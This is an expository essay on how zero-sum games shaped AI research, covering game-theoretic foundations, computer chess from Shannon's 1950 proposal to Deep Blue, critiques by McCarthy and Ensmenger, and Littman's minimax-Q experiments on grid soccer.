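# Zero-sum games in the history of AI research and their effect on what was studied

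## Zero-sum, common-interest and mixed-motive games

Games have served as test problems for AI since the early years of the field. Its best-known results against opponents come from zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Much of ordinary life is not zero-sum. Drivers at a junction, or governments preparing for an epidemic, can all end up better off or all worse off depending on what they do. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued that machine learning had concentrated heavily on games of pure conflict, although these are rare among possible games, and that research should turn towards problems in which agents can gain together. Whether the choice of games mattered depends on what researchers studied and whether methods built for opponents also work among partners.

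### Games, strategies and equilibria

In the technical sense, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions, which is a number measuring how good the outcome is for that player. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. A pure strategy picks one action with certainty, while a mixed strategy picks at random, with a set probability for each action. The same definitions apply to chess, but a pure strategy there must specify a move for every position that could arise, so the full table of strategies and payoffs is too large to write out. Tables with two rows and two columns are enough to show the ideas.

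A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, if players may randomise. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) call it the default solution concept of game theory in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*. The definition considers only changes by a single player, so two players may be in a Nash equilibrium even when both could do better by changing strategies together.

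Games fall into three classes according to how the payoffs relate.

In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to the same total, which need not be zero. Each game in a chess tournament distributes one point, either all to the winner or half to each player in a draw. Subtracting half a point from each player's score makes the total zero and doesn't change how anyone should play. The smallest interesting example is matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin and the row player wins if the coins match. In this table and the ones below, the row player's payoff comes first.

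| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a common-interest game, whatever is better for one player is better for all. *Game Theory Course*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules. Each must decide independently whether to keep left or right, and all that matters is that they choose the same side.

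| Side of the road | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Games between the zero-sum and common-interest extremes are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's (2006) retelling, two suspects in separate interrogation rooms can each confess or deny. The payoffs can be read as years in jail with a minus sign.

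| Prisoner's dilemma | Deny | Confess |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| Confess | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

Any payoffs create the same dilemma if a player does best by confessing alone, second best when both deny, third best when both confess and worst by denying alone. Game theorists usually call the two actions "cooperate" (here, deny) and "defect" (confess). "General-sum" covers all three classes of game because it places no restriction on how the players' payoffs relate.

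Two players can rank the outcomes of a game in opposite order and still have a common interest. Suppose Ann values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 10, and Bob values the same three at 10, 1 and 0. Both would swap the middle outcome for a coin toss between the extremes, which is worth 5 to each of them. Pure conflict therefore requires the players to have opposite preferences over gambles as well. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) gives a general proof that games meeting this condition are zero-sum, up to the choice of payoff scale.

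### The minimax theorem

In matching pennies, a player who has to announce a move first loses, because the opponent can pick the winning reply. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, introduces the central theorem about zero-sum games by asking how much this disadvantage shrinks if the first player has to announce only a mixed strategy and the opponent replies before the move is drawn from it. The disadvantage disappears in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, a result John von Neumann published in 1928.

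Write $A$ for the table of the row player's payoffs, so that $A_{ij}$ is what the row player gets when the players choose row $i$ and column $j$. Let $x$ and $y$ be the mixed strategies of the row and column player. The row player's expected payoff is then $x^{\top}Ay = \sum_{i,j} x_i A_{ij} y_j$, the column player's is the negative of that, and the minimax theorem is the equation

$$\max_{x}\,\min_{y}\; x^{\top}Ay \;=\; \min_{y}\,\max_{x}\; x^{\top}Ay .$$

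On the left side, the row player commits first and the column player replies as harmfully as possible. On the right side, the order is reversed. The two sides are equal, and the number they share is the value of the game. A strategy that secures this value is a minimax strategy, and it gives the best payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent.

In matching pennies, if the row player shows heads with probability $p$, their expected payoff is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ when the opponent shows heads and $1 - 2p$ when the opponent shows tails. A hostile opponent who knows $p$ will choose whichever is smaller, which leaves the row player with $-|2p-1|$. This is largest at $p = \tfrac12$, where it equals 0. By the same calculation, the column player can hold the row player to 0 by also tossing a fair coin, and can do no better. Both sides of the equation are therefore 0, and the fair coin is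 each player's minimax strategy. If the players could not randomise, the two sides would be −1 and 1.

### What makes two-player zero-sum games tractable

Dafoe and colleagues say these games attracted early multi-agent researchers because of their mathematical properties. Researchers can compute an equilibrium efficiently, the equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, and each has a worst-case guarantee.

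The computation is a linear program: it maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Suppose that in matching pennies the row player wins 2 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and the column player loses 2. If the row player shows heads with probability $p$, it expects to win $3p - 1$ against heads and $1 - 2p$ against tails. It chooses $p$ to maximise $v$, where $v$ can exceed neither amount. The two lines cross at $p = \tfrac25$, where $v = \tfrac15$. So the row player should show heads only two times in five, even though heads carries the larger prize, and will gain a fifth of a penny per round on average. A fair coin would guarantee no gain, because an opponent who always showed tails would break even.

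With more actions the program has one constraint per column:

$$\max_{x,\,v}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \le \sum_i A_{ij}x_i \;\text{ for every column } j,$$

where $x$ must be a probability distribution. The column player has a mirror-image program, and by the duality theorem of linear programming the two have the same optimum. That argument is itself a proof of the minimax theorem. The link was apparent very early: as Roughgarden recounts, when George Dantzig explained linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann replied with a long impromptu lecture and a conjecture that the two problems were equivalent. Dantzig went on to prove what *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (2023) describes as an "almost equivalence". Since Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 how to solve linear programs in polynomial time (a running time that grows no faster than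 some fixed power of the size of the input), the same has held for two-player zero-sum games.

Linear programming takes the payoff table as its input, and for chess or Go that table is far too large to write out, so the method does not make such games easy. They still have a well-defined goal, because each has a single value and a strategy that is best in the worst case, however long it may take to find.

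Equilibria in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable because, as Roughgarden proves, a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both are minimax strategies. If both players use minimax strategies, neither can improve on the value of the game, so the pair is an equilibrium. If one player does not, the pair is not an equilibrium, because either that player is getting less than the value and can gain by switching, or the other player can gain by using a reply that pushes the first player's payoff below the value. When a game has several equilibria, the row player's strategy from one and the column player's strategy from another are both minimax strategies. Together they form an equilibrium with the same payoffs, so the players don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play.

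A program that plays a minimax strategy in a two-player zero-sum game earns at least the game's value on average against any opponent. Its builder therefore needs no model of the opponent and no practice against it. The guarantee also provides a natural measure of a strategy, its exploitability, which is how far the strategy falls short of the guarantee against its most dangerous opponent. The drawback is that a minimax strategy may fail to take advantage of a predictable opponent. In ordinary matching pennies, a fair coin earns nothing on average against somebody who always shows heads, while a player willing to gamble on the habit would win every round.

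Simple learning rules work in these games too. In 1949 G. W. Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player plays the best reply to the observed frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in any two-player zero-sum game the average payoffs approach the game's value. Convergence can be very slow, but a smoothed variant, in which players favour better replies without dropping slightly worse ones, brings the average strategies within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to $\log(n)/\epsilon^2$, where $n$ is the total number of actions. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum, three-by-three variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never settles on an equilibrium.

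### How these properties fail elsewhere

Choosing a side of the road has two obvious equilibria, both drivers on the left or both on the right, and each gives the drivers the best payoff in the table. If one driver chooses left and the other chooses right, they collide and both get 0, even though each choice is correct in one of the equilibria. Further calculation from the table would not help, because left and right are exactly alike. The drivers need a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, which helps only if both share it.

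The guarantee also loses most of its value here. A driver can still compute a minimax strategy by assuming that the other is trying to crash. That strategy is to toss a coin, which secures an expected payoff of $\tfrac12$. Two drivers who share a convention each get 1. Since neither driver wants to crash, the cautious strategy gives up half the available payoff to guard against a threat that isn't there.

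Choosing an equilibrium is harder still when the players' interests differ a little. Roughgarden gives the example of two friends who want to have dinner together, but one prefers Italian food and the other Thai. Eating together is worth 2 to the friend whose favourite restaurant is chosen and 1 to the other, and eating alone is worth nothing. Both restaurants are equilibria, with payoffs of (2, 1) and (1, 2), and each friend prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, each picks their own favourite with probability $\tfrac23$. They then miss each other five times out of nine, and each has an expected payoff of only $\tfrac23$, which is less than either would get by giving in. In a zero-sum game all equilibria have the same value, but here knowing that the players are in equilibrium isn't enough to determine their payoffs or whether they eat together.

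The prisoner's dilemma poses a different problem. It has only one equilibrium, which is trivial to find, but both players would do better under another outcome. Confessing saves a suspect one year whether the other confesses or denies. Both therefore confess and serve three years each, although they would have served one each if both had denied. Confessing is also the minimax strategy, since it guarantees a sentence of at most three years, so a program that confessed would have made no mistake by the standards of matching pennies.

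This cannot happen when the payoffs have a fixed total. An outcome that is worse for one player is better for the other, so no outcome can be worse for both. A designer therefore loses nothing by ignoring the opponent's welfare. The skills that would get the suspects out of their dilemma, such as making a credible promise or judging whether to trust one, are useless between two players whose interests are exactly opposed.

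### The cost of finding an equilibrium

For a long time it seemed possible that equilibria of two-player general-sum games would be as easy to compute as those of zero-sum games. Nash had proved that an equilibrium exists, and in the 1960s Lemke and Howson devised an algorithm that always finds one, much as Dantzig's simplex algorithm solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner. Like the simplex algorithm, it can take exponentially many steps on the worst inputs. Researchers later found polynomial-time methods for linear programming, and Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, recall that the parallel encouraged hopes of finding one for equilibria too.

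They instead proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that Christos Papadimitriou introduced in the 1990s. Its defining problem involves a network of one-way paths in which every junction has at most one way in and at most one way out. Given a junction where a path starts, the task is to find the end of a path. The path from that junction must end somewhere, so a solution exists, and a short computation at each junction gives the next one. But the network may contain exponentially many junctions, and nobody knows a general method that is substantially faster than following the path. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou had already proved completeness for games with four players, and other work quickly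 reduced the number to three before the two-player theorem settled the simplest interesting case.

The better-known label NP-complete does not fit the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that NP is about yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes. PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness. It implies difficulty only in the worst case, and only if PPAD contains problems with no polynomial-time solution, as is believed. Many games, including all those in the tables above, can be solved by hand.

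Equilibria can be harder to learn, as well as to compute, in general-sum games than in zero-sum games. The learning results matter because players may reach equilibrium by habit or experience rather than by running an algorithm, so computational difficulty alone may be of limited interest to a student of strategic behaviour. Roughgarden remarks that it may not even be the first complaint about Nash equilibrium, because having many equilibria already limits what the concept can predict. He also presents a theorem by Babichenko and Rubinstein on players who each know only their own payoffs. Even to approximate an equilibrium of a general two-player game, such players must in the worst case exchange an amount of information that grows as a power of the number of actions. In zero-sum games, smoothed fictitious play needs an amount that grows only as the square of the logarithm of that number.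 No learning rule based on such private knowledge can therefore converge quickly in all general-sum games. Milionis and colleagues go further and prove that any game dynamics meeting a minimal set of conditions will fail to converge to equilibrium in some games, however long it runs.

### Three players are already different

The favourable results above are all stated for two-player games. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a jailer who makes no decisions and earns one unit for every year the suspects serve. The jailer earns 2 if both deny, 4 if one confesses and 6 if both do, so the payoffs in every cell sum to zero. The suspects still face the same dilemma. If they could trust each other to deny, each would serve two fewer years than if both confessed, and the jailer would lose four units.

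As Chen and colleagues note, von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern observed in 1944 that adding one player can turn any game with $n$ players into a zero-sum game with $n+1$. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as general two-player games, and being zero-sum does not by itself make a game pure conflict or provide a usable guarantee. With three players, two can usually gain at the third's expense. In three-handed poker, for example, the total number of chips is fixed, but two players who secretly go easy on each other can profit from the third. Games of pure conflict are therefore limited to two players, apart from an artificial exception that Dafoe and colleagues allow for, in which a game splits into separate duels and no outsider can intervene. If a third party can affect the result, there is some common interest.

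### Reinforcement learning

Much of the work on these games since the 1990s relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards instead of from labelled examples. In the standard formulation, which Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, set out, the agent observes the state of its environment at each step and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so it plays the role that a strategy plays in a game. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return

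$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many methods do this by estimating how much return each action in each state will eventually bring, and correcting the estimate after every step. The psychological ancestor is Edward Thorndike's work of 1898 on cats escaping from puzzle boxes; the modern form, with neural networks making the estimates, reached human-level play on 49 Atari video games in 2015.

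A single agent learning alone can aim for the best achievable return, which is a fixed number. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each one's return depends on what the others have learned so far. When two opponents divide a fixed total, the value of the game can serve as the target instead. Two agents learning which side of the road to drive on have no such target, because even an agent that has learned to keep left perfectly gets a return that depends on which side the other chooses.

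## Chess as the model problem of AI, 1944 to 1997

Game theorists were concentrating on zero-sum games before AI had a name. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern established game theory as a subject in 1944 with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and its firmest advice was for two players with opposed interests. The book also covered other games, but for three or more players, von Neumann and Morgenstern mostly asked which coalitions would form. They valued a coalition at whatever it could guarantee against everybody outside it, which is again a minimax value. They gave much less attention to how people reach an agreement and why they keep it.

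In a 1958 article and again in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling granted that game theory had given good advice about pure conflict but complained that it had done much less for situations that mix conflict with mutual dependence. He proposed in RAND's *Prospectus for a Reorientation of Game Theory* to make the zero-sum game a limiting case of the theory instead of its starting point. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he later listed the situations he had in mind, including threats of war, strikes, price wars, blackmail, traffic jams and the disciplining of children.

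One of Schelling's main ideas was that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. If two friends who want to eat together are choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant, the one who prefers Italian can send a message from the Italian restaurant and then switch off the phone. The other then does best to come along. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player never gains by committing first, so someone who studied only such games would have no reason to think about commitment. Myerson recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later credited Schelling with first pointing out its importance. Schelling also studied coordination without communication. When he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if no place or time had been arranged, most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose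 noon.

In the preface to a new edition of his book, Schelling (1980) recalled a scholar of nuclear strategy and arms control who had known before reading it that conflict and common interest could coexist. The scholar had thought the two were separable, and learned from the book that a conflict could be inherently non-zero-sum. This is a single anecdote, but it concerns a reader who already specialized in the subject.

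The background paper for the economics prize that Schelling shared (Nobel Prize, 2005) used chess as its example of the zero-sum games he had turned attention away from. Chess had already been a test problem for computers for ten years when his book appeared.

### Shannon's proposal

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) was the first published article on computer chess. Claude Shannon, who wrote it while working at Bell Telephone Laboratories, conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance. He hoped that solving it would help with other problems: designing electrical filters and switching circuits, routing telephone calls, doing symbolic mathematics, translating languages, orchestrating a melody, making logical deductions, and making simplified military decisions, the only one of these tasks that involves an opponent.

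Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The rules and the goal are sharply defined. The game is neither trivial nor too difficult for a satisfactory solution. People generally think that playing it well requires thought, so a successful program would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking. Finally, the discrete squares and moves suit a digital computer. Shannon did not list the players' opposed interests as a reason.

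Shannon cited von Neumann and Morgenstern for the theorem that every chess position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw if both sides play correctly. The theorem holds because both players can see everything that has happened and there are no dice. For the same reason, chess players don't need to randomise their moves as players of matching pennies do. In principle, a computer could find the right move by following every line of play to the end and working backwards. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side in a typical game, which gives about $10^{120}$ lines of play. A machine checking one per microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

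The practical alternative is to look a few moves ahead and estimate who is winning. Shannon's illustrative estimate, or evaluation function, was

$$f = 200\,\Delta_K + 9\,\Delta_Q + 5\,\Delta_R + 3\,(\Delta_B + \Delta_N) + \Delta_P + 0.1\,\Delta_M + \cdots$$

where $\Delta_K$ is the number of White's kings minus the number of Black's, the next five symbols are the corresponding differences for queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and $\Delta_M$ is the difference in the number of legal moves open to each side. Another term subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn. The large weight on the king ensures that nothing can make up for losing it. Every term is a difference, so whatever helps White counts equally against Black.

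### Minimax search and alpha–beta pruning

A tree with four endpoints shows how a program uses these estimates. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. After each pair of moves, the program stops and evaluates the position in pawns.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 3 |
| A | A2 | 5 |
| B | B1 | 2 |
| B | B2 | 9 |

The tempting ending is B2, where White is the equivalent of a queen ahead. But Black chooses the reply, and will choose the one with the lower score. Move A is therefore worth 3 and move B only 2, so White should play A:

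$$\max\{\min(3,5),\ \min(2,9)\} = \max\{3,2\} = 3.$$

In minimax search, the program starts from the last positions in the tree and works back to the present one, taking the minimum score at each level where Black is to move and the maximum where White is.

Alpha–beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. Several people seem to have invented it independently in the 1950s, among them Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw, and John McCarthy. It works as follows on the small tree.

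1. The program evaluates A1 and gets 3.
2. It evaluates A2 and gets 5. Black would answer with A1, so White can be sure of 3 by playing A. This guaranteed score is alpha.
3. It evaluates B1 and gets 2. Black can now hold White to 2 after B, and perhaps to less.
4. Since 2 is already below 3, White won't play B whatever the score at B2. The program skips that ending.

Beta is the corresponding limit for Black, the lowest score to which Black can already hold White, and the program uses it to skip White's moves in the same way. How much the program can skip depends on the order in which it searches. If it had looked at B2 before B1, it would have had to evaluate all four endings. With good ordering, the savings multiply from level to level. The Computer History Museum puts the effective number of choices per turn in chess at about 6, or sometimes 3, instead of 38. A program can then look roughly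 twice as far ahead in the same time.

Using a single number for each ending builds in the zero-sum assumption. Black takes the minimum because a lower score for White is by definition better for Black. If the four endings kept their values for White but were worth 1, 2, 0 and 4 to Black, Black would answer A with A2 and B with B2. White should then play B, which gives White 9 and Black 4. A minimax program would still play A, and Black would reply A2, leaving White with 5 and Black with 2. With pruning, the program would not evaluate B2, the best ending for both players.

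In a general-sum game, the program can choose moves correctly if it records two numbers for each ending, one per player, and lets each player maximise their own, but the pruning is still unsound. A score of 2 for White at B1 justifies abandoning B only if Black can be expected to choose B1, which depends on payoffs the program has not yet examined.

### Selective search and Samuel's learning program

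Shannon used the term type A for a program that examines every move to a fixed depth. He expected such a program to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond each. The program might also stop halfway through an exchange of queens and score the position as an easy win for one side. He preferred type B, which would follow only promising moves and evaluate only quiet positions. Human players seemed to work this way. Shannon cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered 44 positions before choosing a move.

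Claude Shannon pointed out that his chess machine would never learn from its mistakes, and suggested a second program that would adjust the weights in the evaluation function according to results. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built something close to this for checkers and published it in 1959. His program chose its moves by minimax search and stored positions with the scores the search had given them. When a stored position turned up at the edge of a later search, its score already reflected the earlier search, so the program could in effect see further ahead. The program also learned by comparing its immediate estimate of a position with the estimate from searching ahead, and changing the weights to bring the two closer. It practised by playing thousands of games against itself, a method that the backgammon program TD-Gammon took much further in 1992. Samuel's program reached the level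 of a respectable amateur. He chose checkers because it was simpler than chess but still had strategic depth, and he saw games as a way to develop methods for problems in general.

### The fruit fly of AI

The best-known defence of chess as a research problem came from Alexander Kronrod, a mathematician at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. Physicists there complained that he was using their computer to play chess against Stanford University by telegraph. Kronrod answered that chess was the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, referring to the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. The remark is usually dated to 1965, although McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, thought it was probably 1966. Kronrod eventually lost his directorship over the computer time spent on chess.

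McCarthy, who helped found AI and whose group at Stanford played the other side of the match, explained the comparison with an imaginary exchange set in 1910. Somebody asks the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan why he doesn't work on elephants, which are far more useful than flies. Morgan could reply that flies produce a generation in two weeks, cost little to feed and live by the thousand in a bottle. Chess was likewise supposed to allow cheap, quick experiments whose lessons would apply elsewhere.

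Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, took the comparison between chess and the fruit fly further than its users had intended. Historians of biology had found that the choice of the fruit fly changed what geneticists studied. It favoured research on how traits pass from parents to offspring, which is easy to study in flies, while embryology was neglected. Ensmenger argues that chess similarly steered AI research towards deep search.

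His account depends as much on the customs of chess players as on the rules of the game. Chess had a standard notation, so researchers could draw on a large stock of recorded games, openings and puzzles. It also had numerical ratings, regular tournaments with procedures for settling disputes, and prestige, and many early programmers played it. Minimax search suited these conditions. It was easy to program, hard to break and simple to modify one piece at a time, and it became stronger with every faster computer, without needing new ideas. Chess programmers could show progress every year in a field where researchers often failed to deliver what they had promised. After Chess 4.0, a type A program, won the American computer championship in the early 1970s, nearly everyone abandoned type B.

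Ensmenger makes a strong case about computer chess, but it is less clear whether chess also narrowed AI as a whole. Expert systems, which apply hand-written rules from human specialists, grew out of work in the 1960s and became a business in the 1980s, while chess programmers were moving the other way, towards special hardware for faster search. According to the Computer History Museum, chess programs had become largely irrelevant to the rest of AI by the time one beat the world champion. Support for chess was also limited. McCarthy (1989), in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, recalled persuading an official at DARPA, the American defence research agency, that a student's chess thesis was worthwhile, but the official still asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's money. When Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years failed, he explained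 that he had expected more AI researchers to work on the problem. He had a reputation to protect, but his explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that chess dominated the field.

### Deep Blue and McCarthy's complaint

Progress was steady enough to extrapolate. The best programs' ratings were rising by about 40 points a year and the best humans' by about 2, and *Computer Chess*, published in Dr. Dobb's in 1994, projected that the two would meet in 1997.

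On 11 May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov resigned the last game after 19 moves. *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997) reported it as the first match victory by a computer over a reigning world champion. Deep Blue used a method that Shannon had described in 1950 and expected to play badly, but ran it on a much faster machine. It had 480 custom chess chips and could evaluate 200 million positions per second, a rate at which Shannon's billion evaluations would have taken five seconds.

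The following month, McCarthy (1997) wrote in *AI as Sport*, a review for *Science*, that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

McCarthy named three things human players do that programs would need for harder problems. They consider only promising moves. They recognise that a move that failed in one position will probably fail in a similar one. They divide the board into regions, think about each separately, and then consider how the regions interact. Early programs had used the first two, but programmers dropped them because brute force won more games. McCarthy suggested imagining chess on a board 32 squares wide. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while existing programs could not search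 deeply.

In his 1989 lecture, he used an endgame position to show what he thought was missing. White can win by walking the king around a chain of pawns. Black's king has to stay within a group of eight squares, or a white pawn will become a queen. A human sees that Black's exact moves within that group hardly matter and can therefore plan White's whole walk at once. The programs at that year's world computer championship also solved the position, in three to twenty seconds, by searching through the moves.

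McCarthy admitted that selective search had lost because early programs sometimes discarded the best move. But he objected to winning as the measure of success. It rewarded attention to detail and better hardware, and both sport and commerce gave programmers a motive to keep their improvements secret. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, and others in which human players could consult computers, which he described as collaboration between people and machines instead of mere competition.

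Some of the pessimism about computer chess now looks mistaken. Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that computer chess had found no second use in research like the one population genetics gave the fruit fly. But after the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, Kasparov wrote that the game was still serving as a laboratory of cognition.

### Why chess?

If researchers chose chess because it was a contest with a clear winner, its history fits the later claim that AI research favored conflict. But they may have chosen it because it stood for individual intellect and had fixed rules and rated players, in which case the zero-sum structure looks incidental.

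The researchers' own writings mostly support the second explanation. Shannon's reasons for choosing chess concern its rules, its difficulty, the thought it requires and its fit with digital hardware. Simon called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and wanted to use it to understand human thinking. McCarthy valued being able to compare a program with people at every level of ability. AI researchers also considered checkers, Nim and Go, which are just as much zero-sum games, so a liking for contests cannot explain why they preferred chess. The prestige of chess and its large literature can explain the preference, at least in Europe and America.

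The competitive nature of chess did more to sustain its role as AI's model problem than to establish it. When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the 1960s, AI researchers arranged for him to play one and celebrated when he lost. Matches between American and Soviet programs drew attention during the Cold War, and from 1980 there was a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a world champion. None of this could have happened with a puzzle, which has no loser. Chess was also a convenient measure of progress, but that convenience cannot be fully separated from competition, because chess ratings are calculated from who beat whom. Someone looking in 1950 for a respected intellectual game with exact rules and ranked players would have found mostly contests, whether or not they cared about conflict.

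The complaints of the 1990s don't establish that zero-sum games in particular narrowed AI research either. McCarthy wanted programs that could select, compare and divide up a problem, and he looked forward to research on Go, another zero-sum game, because Go programs would have to do this. He was not asking for programs that could bargain or keep a promise. His evidence and Ensmenger's show only that a popular test problem can narrow the methods people work on.

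The methods that won at chess depended on its zero-sum structure, even if that structure had little to do with why researchers chose the game. Shannon hoped that work on chess would lead to progress in circuit design, translation and logical deduction, and search did prove useful well beyond games, for example in route planning. But minimax, which assumes the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the player, and alpha-beta pruning, which skips positions such an opponent would never allow, help only when there is a hostile opponent.

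## The first multi-agent learning algorithms and their critics, 1994 to 2007

Arthur Samuel's checkers program had trained by playing against itself in the 1950s, but in the early 1990s the mathematics of reinforcement learning still described a single learner in an environment that did not itself learn. The standard single-agent model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities governing the environment stay fixed. A second learner breaks this assumption because its behaviour keeps changing.

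In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Michael Littman borrowed a more general model, the Markov game, from game theory. The agents' combined actions set the probabilities for the next state, and each agent receives its own reward and tries to maximise its own return. The model is general-sum, so it covers drivers choosing which side of the road to use as well as opponents in a contest.

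Littman considered only games between two players with opposed goals, which need only a single reward function. He acknowledged that this restriction ruled out "important phenomena such as cooperation", but the model still included Markov decision processes (games in which the opponent has only one action) and matching pennies (a game with only one state).

### From Q-learning to minimax-Q

Littman built on Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins had proposed in 1989 for a single agent. The quality $Q(s,a)$ of an action is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. The value of a state is the quality of its best action:

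$$V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

The agent starts with arbitrary estimates of these numbers. Whenever it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it moves its estimate part of the way towards what it has just seen:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers the learning rate slowly enough, the estimates converge to the true values, even if the agent never knows the transition probabilities.

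Against an opponent, the result of an action depends on what the opponent does at the same moment. Littman therefore kept a separate estimate $Q(s,a,o)$ for every combination of the agent's action $a$ and the opponent's action $o$. In each state these estimates form a payoff table like the one for matching pennies. The agent cannot simply aim for the largest entry, because the opponent chooses the column. Littman used the table's minimax value instead:

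$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{o}\,\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o),$$

where $\pi$ is a mixed strategy. The update has the same form as before:

$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,].$$

Suppose a pair of actions leads to a state whose table is the lopsided version of matching pennies, in which the agent wins 2 if both coins show heads. That state is worth $\tfrac15$. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the estimate for the pair moves towards 0.18. A learner that used the largest entry in the table instead would move it towards 1.8.

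Littman called the method minimax-Q. It is slow because it has to solve a linear program at every step. In games with alternating moves, such as checkers and Go, a program can instead take the minimum and maximum directly, as in chess search.

### Grid soccer

Littman tested minimax-Q on a two-player soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. On each turn, both players choose to stand still or move north, south, east or west, and the computer carries out the two choices in random order. A player scores by carrying the ball into the goal. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player gets the ball, so a good defender stands where the attacker wants to go. Because a defender can always stop a predictable attack, an attacker has to randomise, for example between standing still and moving south, to be sure of a chance to score.

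Littman trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used minimax-Q and two used ordinary Q-learning, which took no account of the opponent's actions. For each method, one policy trained against a random player and one against another learner of the same design. Littman then froze the policies and tested each one against three opponents: a random player, a hand-built player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a "challenger", a Q-learner trained to beat the frozen policy. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

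| Opponent in the test | Minimax-Q, practised against random | Minimax-Q, practised against minimax-Q | Q-learning, practised against random | Q-learning, practised against Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hand-built | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| Challenger | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The random player was too weak to show differences between the policies. A Q-learner did best against the hand-built player, but Littman examined its play and concluded that it had found, by luck, a defence that worked perfectly against that one opponent. Both Q-learners proved fragile against the challengers, with one losing all 5,500 of its completed games and the other all 1,200.

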